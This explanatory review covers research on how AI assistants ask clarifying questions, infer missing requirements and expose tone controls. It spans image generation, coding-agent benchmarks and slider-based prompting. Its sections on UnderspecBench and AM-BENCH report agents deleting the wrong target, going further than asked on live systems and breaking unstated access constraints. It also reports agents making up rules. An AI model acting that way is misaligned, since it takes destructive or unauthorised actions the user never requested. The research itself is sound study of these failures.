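The 76 participants each completed six sessions, for a total of 456. In each session, the participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered up to 15 questions from the assistant, stopping whenever they wanted. The assistant then wrote a description, which the participant did not see, and an image generator produced one picture from it. Each participant had three sessions with the untrained model and three with the version trained on patient users, in random order. The researchers told participants that a $2 bonus depended on how well their pictures matched the photographs. The researchers registered the design in advance but later slightly relaxed one exclusion rule, which affected three people.

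| Average per session | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity between the picture and the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Gain in similarity between the text and the full description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 8 min 54 s | 7 min 20 s |
| Tokens used by the model | 5,563 | 2,698 |

The gains are improvements in the final result over what the participant's first prompt would have produced. To measure similarity, a separate model turns each picture or text into a long list of numbers. The score depends on how closely two lists point in the same direction, and 1 is a perfect match. Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, and providers commonly charge by the token.

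The trained assistant's questions improved the match about twice as much as the untrained one's, in less time and with half the tokens. But both improvements are small in absolute terms, and nobody asked the participants whether they could see the difference or liked the pictures better. Their first prompts were already quite full, with a median of 74 words, which may have left little room for improvement. On one measure, the final text matched the photograph slightly less well than the first prompt had, with either assistant. M R and colleagues suspect that this score is sensitive to the length of the text.

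The trained assistant's raw advantage in matching the photograph was 0.0075. Adjusting for the number of questions and the choice of photograph raised it to 0.0141 (95% confidence interval 0.0045 to 0.0237). The adjusted figure is higher because people answered fewer of the trained assistant's questions, so each answer improved the match more. The raw figure is probably the better guide to what a user would gain, since users decide when to stop answering and the questions may influence that decision.

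The results also suggest that the questions mattered. The trained assistant had no significant advantage among people who answered at most one question, but a clear advantage among those who answered three to five.

It is less clear why people answered fewer questions. The researchers suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough. That would be good news, but it would also mean changing the researchers' simulation of impatience, which ignored how good the questions were. People may also stop because the questions have become tiring. The trained assistant asked fewer yes/no questions and more like "What specific elements should be included in the scene composition". Its questions were about 21 words longer on average, and answers were about 17 words longer. The sessions were shorter, and time is a fair measure of effort, but nobody measured how demanding the sessions felt.

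Questions can also make people less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of people using an assistant that asked questions before answering, participants were least likely to report a violation in the parts of a decision that the assistant had asked about. A shop owner who has just told the assistant to put the logo at the top left may assume it is there. The researchers suggest that the assistant should double-check those parts itself. Less careful checking could not have made a difference in the image study, because participants had no chance to correct the picture.

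### Earlier assistants that asked

M R and colleagues compared their assistant only with its own untrained version, so their results don't show how it would perform against a larger model or another method of asking about missing details.

They name the image agents Hahn and colleagues built in 2024 as perhaps the closest earlier work. Those agents asked questions before generating a picture and kept an editable graph of what they inferred the user wanted. Their simulated users could see the intended picture. But the agents followed written instructions on how to ask, such as avoiding redundant questions, rather than learning through practice.

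Other researchers had already trained assistants on simulated conversations. According to M R and colleagues, CollabLLM (2025) rewarded task performance, efficiency and engagement together, and its developers tested it with real people doing open-ended writing. UserRL (2025) used tasks such as travel planning and puzzles, and included a preliminary study of only five people. Later that year, *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) described an agent called Nous, trained to question users to resolve its uncertainty about what they wanted. Hiding known details from the assistant also lets researchers measure precisely what was missing and how much of it the assistant found out.

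### Why this may not help with the shop's blue

Every detail hidden in the training came from a sentence someone had written, so the training, like Zhang, Knox and Choi's method, is better suited to requirements that users leave out than to those they struggle to put into words.

The judge computes the reward from the assistant's text alone, so it can miss errors in the picture. Suppose last year's sale poster were in DOCCI and its description included "a blue background". The simulated user would answer "blue", the assistant would write "blue", and the judge would give full marks even if the picture came out navy, the wrong shade.

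The training may even discourage the assistant from asking about the shade. When a description doesn't mention a detail, the simulated user says that it has no preference, as it did in about 15% of the answers the researchers checked. If the assistant asked about the exact blue, it would often get that reply and gain no information, even though the shop owner does have a preference that isn't in any written description.

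The human participants were in a more realistic position because they could see all the colours and distances in a photograph, but they still had to answer in words. One told the untrained assistant that something was "about the same shade of bright lite green". A person looking at the photograph would understand this, but the assistant couldn't tell which green it was. The similarity scores compare whole pictures, so they take colours into account, but they don't measure how much of the remaining difference came from things people couldn't describe.

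Questions about a photograph are also easier to answer than questions about a vague idea. If the assistant asks how many chimneys the house has, the participant can count them. Someone who wants "a cosy house" may have no answer until they see a picture. M R and colleagues say their results need testing on people whose preferences are uncertain or still changing.

### Choosing among nine pictures

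Users who can't describe what they want can choose among pictures instead. *Preference-Guided Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2026) describes a system called APPO that works this way. The user writes a short prompt naming the main objects, and a language model turns it into nine different prompts, for example with different styles or lighting. The user then selects whichever of the nine resulting pictures are closest to what they want. They don't have to explain the choice or see the prompts.

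Suppose the user selects two images. APPO keeps the prompts for those two and fills the other seven places in the next round. For three of them, it compares the selected prompts with the rejected ones, infers what the user seems to like, and rewrites rejected prompts in that direction. For the other four, it mixes the two selected prompts and changes some of the words. If the three rewritten prompts are very similar to the two selected ones, it makes bigger changes to the other four so that the nine images don't all look alike. Finally, it checks for objects missing from the original request and restores them.

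In simulated tests, the full system improved the match with a target by about 20%, but by less than 10% when the researchers removed either of its two ways of making new prompts.

Li and colleagues then had 16 people use APPO and three alternatives: a tool for editing prompts, a system that took written feedback, and an assistant that asked clarifying questions. Each person tried to match a given picture and then made one of their own choosing. On average, they were satisfied after fewer than four rounds with APPO and more than six with the editing tool. APPO also took significantly less time than the assistant that asked questions, and people found it less mentally demanding. Some were uncomfortable with how many questions the assistant asked. The times exclude the roughly 20 seconds needed to generate each set of nine pictures, and the participants were all aged 24 to 28, so the exact advantage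 might not carry over to other users and tools.

People also felt less able to express themselves with APPO, which makes sense because they could only select pictures. APPO failed in two of 32 trials, and both failures show the limits of this method. One participant wanted Jörmungandr, the serpent of Norse myth, but couldn't remember the name and asked for a big creature with a long, coiled body. APPO tried various fantasy creatures but never found it. A single question, such as whether the creature came from a particular mythology, might have helped more than ten rounds of pictures. The other participant wanted many features at once and selected pictures that each had some of them. Those pictures also had unwanted features, and the system couldn't determine which features had led the participant to select them.

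So choosing works best once the system knows what the picture is of. For the shop's poster, the assistant could ask whether to show flowers or lambs, then let the owner choose among styles. M R and colleagues suggest combining the two methods in this way but have not tried it.

Choosing would probably also help with the blue, though not completely. APPO spares the owner from finding the words, but it still changes only the words of a prompt. If "dusty slate blue" and "muted teal" both come out slightly wrong, the owner can pick the nearer one and hope the next round is closer, but a colour picker would be more exact.

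A simulated user can also answer by choosing images instead of using words. For *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues collected human raters' preferences over successive sets of images. They combined these with existing datasets to model what different types of users prefer and choose, as part of building an agent that improves a set of pictures over several rounds. Training on choices could in principle capture a preference for a certain shade of blue even if no rater could describe it, as long as the pictures they saw varied in that shade.

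An assistant can also use pictures to ask about missing details. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) presents a method for identifying the visual feature that would be most informative to ask about and asking about it with generated images, so the user has less to put into words.

### Questions that take less effort to answer

Even among questions in words, some are much easier to answer than others. "Should the logo be on the left?" takes a second to answer, while "How would you describe the mood you want?" may take a minute of thought. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took this into account in *Agentic Model Predictive Questioning Control in Visual Design*, which introduces A-MPQC, a method for designing webpages and advertising banners.

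The assistant plans several questions ahead, asks one, and then revises the plan based on the answer. It also estimates whether the user would answer a question or reject it, so it favours easier formats such as yes/no questions. The model needs no retraining. According to Wang and colleagues, the resulting designs matched users' intentions better, and took users less effort, than those from assistants that always used one format, such as multiple-choice or open questions. But the users were simulated, and a language model estimated the effort, so the study does not show that people would find the questions less tiring.

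M R and colleagues' training, by contrast, led to fewer yes/no questions, and real people finished sooner. The two results may not conflict. A yes/no question can at best halve the possibilities, so finding one typeface among 16 equally likely ones takes four questions, while a user who knows the name can give it in a single answer. If the user doesn't know the name but would recognise the typeface, asking for the name doesn't help, and four quick comparisons are reasonable.

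## Software agents: requirements the user left out or does not know

A shop's online checkout keeps timing out, so the owner asks a coding agent to add a module that retries the payment. According to the payment logs, a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation got lost. If the agent does just what the owner asked, many customers will pay twice.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) uses this example to argue that an agent should treat an instruction as evidence of what the user needs, not as the whole goal. Charging each order once is an undiscovered requirement, so an open question to the owner probably won't reveal it, but the agent can find it by reading the logs. The owner could easily answer "Should each customer pay only once?", but the agent would have to spot the problem before it thought to ask.

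### Testing agents with a user who does not know

Liu and colleagues distinguish three sets of requirements. The stated requirements are what the user's instruction covers, in this case retrying failed payments. The true requirements are what the finished work must satisfy, including charging each order exactly once. The inferred requirements are the agent's estimate of the true ones. That estimate starts from the instruction, and a good agent revises it as it reads files and runs experiments.

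The TiGanEval benchmark has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, such as planning a machine-learning experiment. Each task has five true requirements that a program can check, and the agent can discover all five from the project's code and records or by running experiments. Each task also has a full instruction, which states all five requirements, and a partial one, which is what someone with an incomplete understanding of the project might write and may include a mistaken idea of how to fix the problem. The partial instruction covers none of the five requirements in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%.

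The simulated user knows only what the person it represents would know. If the agent asks about anything else, the simulated user should reply "I do not know" and tell the agent to look in the project. An agent with a partial instruction can submit its work up to four times. After a failed attempt, the simulated user learns of one bad consequence, such as a customer paying twice, and complains about it without knowing which rule the work broke.

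With the full instruction, eight leading models met all five requirements in 61 to 83% of tasks. With the partial instruction, their success rates on the first submission were 53 to 67 percentage points lower. GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 64.1% to 10.9%, and the best model, MiMo-v2.6-Pro, fell from 81.3% to 28.1%. MiMo-v2.6-Pro reached 62.5% when allowed four submissions, but by then the user had complained about up to three failures. A task counts as a failure even if the model meets four of the five requirements. GPT-5.6-Sol still met 48.8% of the individual requirements on its first try with the partial instruction, compared with 88.8% with the full one.

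These results come from a prompt that told the agents to treat the user's messages as evidence. When another prompt told them to carry out explicit requests literally, they met 16 to 34 percentage points fewer of the requirements on the first submission. The literal prompt forbids agents to infer extra requirements from the records, so the gap measures the value of inference, not how much an ordinary agent would gain from a better prompt. Requiring the agent to investigate and write a plan before editing anything did not raise the success rate of any of the three models tested that way, and two of them met fewer requirements than they did without it. They often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

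The agents often had the evidence they needed. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts and attributed 72 to poor use of evidence. In 25, the agent made up a rule instead of using the one the project defined. In another 21, the agent ran a test whose output revealed the violation but didn't fix it. The agents did worse on the research tasks, probably because a program that charges twice produces a visible error when the agent runs it, while an experiment that lacks a proper control runs without errors.

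### How often this happens in real projects

The people and models that built these tasks deliberately removed statements of the rules from the project files, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about everyday work. Liu and colleagues instead looked at 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, which averaged 17 user messages each. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later turned out to be necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the session up to that point.

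The annotators judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of these requirements from the evidence available just before the user raised them. The other 48% had to come from the user. The evidence included errors that had come up during the work, so a careful agent could not necessarily have known half of the requirements at the start. The figures don't distinguish requirements that users had known all along from those they thought of only on seeing the agent's work.

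### When only the user knows

In one example from *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reply to her husband's email and move that night's family dinner. Her preferred time isn't in her calendar, messages or anywhere else the agent can look, so it has to ask her. *MultiVerse* tested twelve models on simulated versions of 35 services, including Gmail and Slack. In 100 of the tasks, the agent needed information that only the simulated user knew. Agents were prompted to search the apps first and ask for whatever was missing.

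In 29.5% of the attempts at these tasks, the agent finished without a reply from the user. Of those attempts, 4.7% succeeded, compared with 50.5% of the attempts in which the user replied. Some of that difference may come from better models asking more often. The share of attempts with a reply ranged from 47.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 96.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Agents probably finish without a reply less often in ordinary use, because the annotators kept tasks that a reference model had failed without help, and designed these 100 tasks so that consulting the user was the difficult part.

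An agent can also investigate for too long. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol made more than 150 tool calls searching the services for a detail that only the user had. It was running in OpenClaw, one of the study's harnesses (the programs that give a model its instructions and carry out its tool calls). In a simpler harness, the same model asked the user and got the answer.

Agents therefore need to judge where information is likely to be missing. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six earlier models on 500 descriptions of software problems with details removed, and gave the complete versions to a simulated user. The models hardly ever asked questions unless the prompt told them to, and Qwen 3 Coder did not ask even when the prompt called questions critical to success. When required to ask, all six models solved more problems, and Claude Sonnet 4 did 89% as well as it had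 with complete descriptions.

The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked about four questions on average. Qwen 3 Coder asked six, including some it could have answered from the code, and gained only slightly more information than Claude Sonnet 4. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that the user was unlikely to know. These models are out of date, but it still seems sensible for an agent to explore the code first and ask only about how the user wants the program to behave.

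### Acting on the wrong target

An agent that neither looks nor asks has to guess, which is riskier when it can delete things. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied this with UnderspecBench, which has 69 families of operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a code repository or undoing a release. Within each family, the system and the correct action stay the same and only the instruction changes, in three respects:

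- Clarity of intent has four levels, from an explicit request to one that barely indicates what the user wants done.
- Clarity of target also has four levels, from a unique name to something like "the old one", which fits several objects.
- Possible damage has two levels. The instruction places the action either in a contained test area or on a shared live system.

This gives 32 versions of each task. The agents could run commands without approval, and a program compared the system before and after to identify what they had changed.

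Across five combinations of model and harness, agents acted on the wrong target in 13 to 32% of runs and went further than necessary in 25 to 44%. Many runs had both problems. At least one occurred in 27 to 46% of all runs, and in 56 to 68% of the runs in which the agent took action.

Among runs in which the agent acted, the share with a correct and suitably limited action fell most when the target was vague, from 67.9% with the clearest targets to 8.6% with the vaguest. Vague intent lowered that share from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents acted almost as often in high-risk runs (64.0%) as in low-risk ones (65.5%). They would have to hesitate much more on a live system to follow OpenAI's rule about keeping irreversible harm low.

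Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but did not do so consistently as the intent became vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target is easier to ask about, because an agent that sees three old branches, for example, can ask which one the user means. On this account, a vague intent gives the agent nothing so specific to ask about, and a warning that the system is live doesn't identify a missing fact.

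The harness also affected how often Codex-5.1-mini asked a question. It did so in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing what it would do. The tests used a few models, most of them small, with the usual approval steps switched off, so the rates don't predict how often agents cause accidents at companies that keep those steps.

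### Missing rules rarely prompt a question

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a wider set of gaps. They rewrote 48 tasks so that the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints on what the agent may access or change were vague or missing. They ran every pairing of five models and four harnesses, 20,160 runs in total. They checked separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it kept to the constraints, and counted a run as successful only if the agent did both.

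| Instruction | Finished | Kept to constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success if questions got answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents mostly failed to finish when the instruction left out the goal. Leaving out the constraints didn't make them finish less often, but they nearly always broke a rule, partly because the test still enforced rules that the instruction no longer mentioned. An agent may have no reason to think it shouldn't open a file if the instruction doesn't say so.

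In three of the harnesses, agents asked a question in only 9 to 11% of the runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 27% in the fourth, NullClaw. Nobody answered these questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. For example, suppose agents ask in 30% of runs. If they would otherwise fail all of those runs but would succeed in 80% of them with complete instructions, answers add 0.3 × 80 = 24 percentage points to the success rate. Huang and colleagues estimated a gain of about this size when the instructions left out the goal.

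The gain for missing constraints was only 3 points. Answers can help only when the agent asks, and agents rarely asked about a rule they had no sign of. A shop owner therefore has reason to mention limits such as "don't email any customers" at the start, even if they seem obvious.

### When and how to ask

An agent might prepare a report by calendar quarter before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how such delays affect an agent's success. The researchers removed a detail from each instruction and had a simulated user supply it after the agent had completed 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the usual number of actions. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

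| Missing detail | Never supplied | After 10% | After 50% | After 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tool-use tasks | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, short tool-use tasks | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, code repair | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, code repair | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Constraint, code repair | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

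Information about the goal was most useful at the start of the short tasks. These took only 6 to 20 actions, so "after 10%" means after one or two. Information about an input, such as the name of a data file, lost its value more gradually, perhaps because the agent could sometimes find the file itself.

Gulati and colleagues also state that giving an agent information after the midpoint of a task is worse than giving it none. Their code-repair results contradict this, since even an answer given 90% of the way through was better than no answer. The clearest support for the claim is the row for inputs in short tasks, but the drop there from 33% to 25% amounts to about two cases. The groups were small, which also explains how agents could do better with a late answer than with a complete instruction.

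When models could choose when to ask questions, they asked late or not at all. Each model ran 100 sessions on a set of office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52 of them, and its first came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, starting about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. An agent should probably settle the goal before it starts, but explore its environment before asking about inputs. This advice doesn't cover problems like the double payments, where the agent needs to investigate before it knows there is anything to discuss.

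An agent's questions should also cover what is missing without taking many turns. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests this with 750 programming problems made unclear by removing the goal, removing technical details or replacing a precise term with a vague one. It measures how many of the user's main intentions the agent's questions cover, how many of the missing details the agent recovers, and how many turns the conversation takes. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the details in an average of 1.5 turns, often by putting several questions in one message. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% in 2.4 turns. It tended to ask about one detail, wait for the answer, and only then identify another it needed.

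The average number of turns alone is misleading because it ignores details that the agent never recovered. Aider, a coding tool running GPT-5, averaged only 1.6 turns but recovered 40% of the details. A combined score therefore averages credit across all the missing details, with 1 / log₂(t + 1) for a detail the agent learned in turn t and 0 for one it never recovered. If a request leaves out the sort order and the data type, an agent that learns both in the first turn scores 1. An agent that learns the sort order in the first turn and the data type in the third scores (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75.

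The score is based on the number of turns, not the user's effort, so asking ten questions in one message carries no greater penalty than asking one. A scripted user answers all ten, but a busy person might answer only the first two.

### Asking, inferring or stopping

Habits that help an agent on one of these benchmarks could hurt it on another. In TiGanEval, an agent succeeds by reading the project, and asking the user questions rarely helps. In MultiVerse, persisting with that approach wastes 150 tool calls. ClarEval gives an agent credit for asking about the sort order, but not for guessing it correctly.

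UnderspecBench's main success rate counts only completed actions, so an agent gets no credit for stopping to ask a question, even when "the old branch" could mean any of three branches and asking is surely right. Ji and colleagues accept that not acting can be the safe choice, and they report questions separately. A company that picked its agent by the success rate alone would choose the configuration with DeepSeek-V4, which had the highest rate of safe success (36.8%) but also acted on the wrong target most often and asked a question in only 1.7% of runs.

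Agents should be much freer to infer how to do a job properly than to infer extra jobs. A check that prevents double payments only affects how the agent carries out the retry the owner requested, whereas deleting two more branches because they also look old extends the request to new objects. This distinction can reconcile two benchmarks that seem to conflict on initiative. TiGanEval requires an agent to do things the user never mentioned, while UnderspecBench penalises one for doing more than necessary.

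Even in the payments example, the agent may eventually need to ask the owner a question. If the logs show that some customers have already paid twice, the owner has to decide whether to refund them automatically or contact them first. The agent should also explain why it didn't just add a retry. TiGanEval doesn't reward this, because its checks cover only the work the agent delivers.

### Simulated users who know the answer

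Most of these studies assume that the user can answer. ClarEval's user follows a script containing the missing details, and Ambig-SWE's has the complete problem description and the locations of the files to change. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that real users may be less cooperative. MultiVerse's simulated user answers only direct questions, but it has the correct answer to each question that matters. AM-Bench's estimates assume that any question produces the complete instruction. If real users could supply the missing information only half the time, the estimated gain of 24 points for missing goals would shrink to about 12.

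A user who lacks information is harder to simulate. When Liu and colleagues had their simulated user rewrite 30 messages five times each, 6 of the 150 rewrites misstated what that user had observed. In one original message, the project owner said they didn't know whether two faults were connected, but a rewrite treated them as the same fault.

None of these benchmarks tests requirements that are hard to put into words. The owner of the online shop could have typed "charge each order once" if they had known about the problem, and the user with the dinner plans can type "half past seven". As in the training on image requests, the simulated users' answers already exist as text. An agent may not be able to learn hard-to-express requirements by reading the project, since no log records how much less stiff a poster's wording should be.

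To test how agents handle requirements the user does not know, researchers would need a simulated user who can reject a draft but can't say what would be right. The complaints in TiGanEval come closest, because they describe a bad result without stating the requirement behind it. The leading models met 45% of these requirements in the next submission and another 15% in the one after that, but met the remaining 40% in neither.

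## Tone and style: turning words in a prompt into sliders and menus

Like the shop owner's "a bit less stiff", "more concise" gives the assistant a direction but no amount. If the next draft is too short, the owner can type "not that concise", but the assistant still has to guess how much longer to make it. A participant in the study reported in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had this trouble with an ordinary chatbot: "I wanted 50%, but it compressed to 20%." That participant could have asked for half as many words, but the owner can't ask for a specific amount of stiffness because it has no unit.

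Adding an adverb may not help much. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) tested ten adverbs by telling Claude Haiku 4.5 that architects should spend, for example, "slightly" more time on innovation, and having it choose a percentage. The ten words led to only five typical answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all produced 50%, "moderately" produced 45%, and "drastically" produced 70%. When the prompt gave the current share as 75%, all ten words led to 80%. When the prompt asked for a specific percentage, the model followed it exactly. Dividing up working hours differs greatly from writing prose, but adverbs are unlikely to convey an amount of formality more precisely.

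In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) tested how models rewrite prose when given instructions such as "make this slightly more formal". They used formulas to score each text from 0 to 1 on formality, reading difficulty, variety of vocabulary and length. Suppose a user wants formality to rise from 0.3 to 0.5 and reading difficulty to stay at 0.4, but the rewrite scores 0.6 on both. Formality has overshot by 0.1, half the requested change, and reading difficulty has risen by 0.2 as a side effect. Chang and colleagues divide the side effect by the size of the whole change, which here gives 0.2 / √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.55. The best model's median was 0.72, so the unwanted part of a change was typically about as large as the wanted part. Larger models came closer to the right amount but had nearly as many side effects as smaller ones.

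### Four kinds of control in one prompt

Zhang and colleagues' technique, Malleable Prompting, turns phrases in the user's prompt into controls. In their example, a user asks for a three-paragraph blog post comparing the iPhone 15 and the Pixel 8. She isn't sure what else to specify, so she clicks a button that adds suggestions. The prompt now asks for a funny post that compares price and hardware and includes a table. After another click, a language model finds the phrases that express preferences and gives each one a control.

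| Type of attribute | Phrase in the prompt | Control | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical (one of several options) | "price and hardware" | Menu | Replaces the words in the prompt |
| Numeric (a countable quantity) | "3 paragraphs" | Stepper, which raises or lowers a number | Replaces the number in the prompt |
| Binary (present or absent) | "Add a table for comparison" | Toggle | Switches the phrase's influence on or off |
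| Continuous (a matter of degree) | "funny" | Seven-point slider | Scales the phrase's influence |

Alice can also select any phrase and choose a control for it herself. She splits "price and hardware" into two menus, changes them to "design" and "camera", and turns up "funny". Later she types "sarcastic", makes it a slider too, and turns "funny" down. A diagram keeps every draft with its settings, so she can return to an earlier one.

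The menu and the stepper mostly save typing, but the slider does something Alice could not do by typing. If she changes 3 to 4 with the stepper, the model receives the same prompt as if she had typed 4, and may or may not follow it.

### How a slider changes the next word

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability, choosing one, and repeating the process. (Strictly, it chooses tokens, not words.) At each step, Malleable Prompting computes these probabilities with "funny" in the prompt and again without it. The difference shows how strongly "funny" favours each word at that point, and the slider scales that difference:

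log p(x) = log p(x without "funny") + λ × [log p(x with "funny") − log p(x without "funny")]

Here x is a candidate word and λ is the slider's value, from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. At λ = 0, the model writes as if "funny" were not in the prompt. At λ = 1, it writes as if Alice had typed the word, and above 1 it exaggerates the word's effect. A toggle uses the same formula but allows only 0 and 1.

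Suppose the draft so far ends with "The camera is" and only two words can come next, "excellent" and "ridiculous". Without "funny" in the prompt, their probabilities are 80% and 20%. With it, they are 50% each. So "funny" multiplies the probability of "ridiculous" by 2.5 and that of "excellent" by 0.625. At λ = 2, the system applies each multiplier twice:

- "ridiculous": 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.25
- "excellent": 0.8 × 0.625² = 0.3125

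Dividing both by their total, 1.5625, gives 80% for "ridiculous" and 20% for "excellent". The slider's seven positions give these probabilities:

| λ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ridiculous" | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% | 94% |
| "excellent" | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% | 11% | 6% |

The same quantities show which words a control influenced. For each word in the draft, the system divides its probability at the current settings by its probability with that one control set to zero. At λ = 2, the ratio for "ridiculous" is 80/20 = 4, so if Alice clicks on "funny", the word appears in green because the slider made it more likely. If the draft contained "excellent" instead, that word's ratio would be 20/80 = 0.25 and it would appear in red. Words with a ratio close to 1 get no highlight.

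With several sliders, the system adds their scaled differences. It measures each preference without the others in the prompt, so it can count overlapping preferences twice. If "sarcastic" favoured "ridiculous" as strongly as "funny" does, setting both sliders to 1 would raise the probability of "ridiculous" to 80%, although typing both words might raise it much less. Each slider or toggle also needs an extra pass through the model for every token. Alice's two sliders and one toggle require five passes instead of one, though these can run in parallel.

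*Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) had already scaled the same kind of difference for facts about the user. When the user says "I am a toddler" and asks about Newton's second law, the model's explanation becomes more babyish as the value rises. The paper's scale is shifted by one, so 0 is the ordinary prompt and −1 removes the fact's influence.

### Comparison with a number in the prompt

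A simpler way to specify an amount is to write it into the prompt, for example "formality: 2/7". Zhang and colleagues compared this with their own method on 100 writing prompts and 35 qualities, controlling up to three at a time. They set each quality to a level from 1 to 7, and a language model rated how strongly it came through on the same scale. With perfect control, raising the setting by one level would raise the rating by one point. The average rise was 0.61 points with their method and 0.32 with numbers in the prompt. In another analysis, with a different model as judge, the figures were 0.58 and 0.31. A judge model agreed only moderately with people when the ratings were checked.

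The new method's advantage was largest for qualities that numbers hardly affected. For "tense", the rise was 0.10 with numbers and 0.99 with the new method. But the new method did worse than numbers for "friendly", "warmth", "generous", "agreeable" and "active", several of which people might want to adjust in an email. Perhaps models already write in such a friendly tone that adding "friendly" to the prompt changes few probabilities, leaving little for the slider to amplify.

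The comparison is also weak evidence about the slider that users get. In the test, λ ran from −10 to 10 in steps of about 3.3. The finished slider runs only from 0 to 3, less than one of those steps, because higher values added little and negative ones were hard to interpret. The results suggest that this range contains most of the upward effect, but not that its seven positions are evenly spaced or work better than a typed number.

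A slider can change the content as well as the tone. In one set of published excerpts, a model explains what a large language model is at four levels of "playful". The plainest excerpt includes a warning that such models may produce incorrect or biased information, but the three more playful ones omit it. Alice would have to read the draft closely to notice the omission, since the highlights only mark words that are there. The red highlights are not very reliable either. When the researchers moved a slider, the probabilities of 85% of the green words changed in the expected direction, but only 58% of the red ones did, compared with 67% of words with no highlight.

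Training could make written instructions work better. Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a small model, rewarding it for rewrites that scored close to the requested formality and reading difficulty. The average error in the amount of change fell from 99% to 29% of the change requested. Side effects rose slightly, from 0.15 to 0.16, but the untrained model had avoided some of them by returning 13% of the texts unchanged.

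### The study with 12 people

Zhang and colleagues tested the whole system with 12 people aged 24 to 37 who all used AI for writing every day. Each person did one task with Malleable Prompting and another with an ordinary chat that used the same small model, Qwen3-8B. One task was an email about a schedule change, written in turn for a colleague, a manager and a client. The other was an explanation of large language models for tech-savvy readers, the general public and middle-school children. For each version, participants saw a finished text and tried to reproduce it by prompting, without editing the output. They had 15 minutes per task.

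A rater who did not know which system had produced each text gave it one point for each of four preferences it met, such as an apologetic tone. A second rater reviewed the scores. Texts averaged 3.61 with Malleable Prompting and 3.31 with the chat, a difference of about one preference in every three texts. Participants rated their sense of control at 6.25 out of 7 with Malleable Prompting and 4.08 with the chat. They rated how well they could convey what they wanted at 6.00 and 4.75, but this difference was not significant.

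A slider is mainly for setting how strong a tone is, but the scoring doesn't measure that. A grovelling email gets the same point for an apologetic tone as one that apologises just enough. The study therefore suggests that people got the right kind of tone more often, but not that they got the right amount. Malleable Prompting also came with suggestions, highlights and the diagram of drafts, any of which could explain the difference. With only 12 participants, the size of the benefit is uncertain too.

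How people used the controls is better evidence that amounts are the difficult part. Sliders made up about half of the 530 controls participants created, but 86% of the later adjustments. Eight participants preferred plain prompting for simple, well-defined tasks, and four pointed out that deleting a phrase could do the same thing as a toggle. Three found the word-by-word highlights too detailed, and one explained that they judged tone from the text as a whole.

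### When the user doesn't know which slider to ask for

A slider for "funny" is only useful to someone who knows they want to change the humour. The suggestion button helps with this. Participants used it for 22 of their 24 first prompts and sent 17 of those without changing the suggestions. But Alice never asked for a funny post. She may have wanted one all along, or she may have accepted the idea because it was offered.

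*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) finds possible sliders by looking at how a model's responses vary. The system generates 30 responses to the same prompt and identifies up to three main ways the model's internal activations differ between them. For each, another model compares responses from the two extremes and gives the difference a name, which becomes the slider's label. For an urgent message about a software crash, the sliders were urgency, formality and directness.

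In a study with 16 people, everyone found DimSteer less mentally demanding than prompting, and tasks took an average of 3.2 minutes instead of 5.7. Fifteen said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. One wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable but had not known how to describe that quality, and liked a slider labelled "Dissonance". But only nine felt more in control with DimSteer than with prompting, and participants split evenly on which they would use for their own writing. That may be partly because the researchers had told them to rely on the sliders instead of typing, and several wanted to do both.

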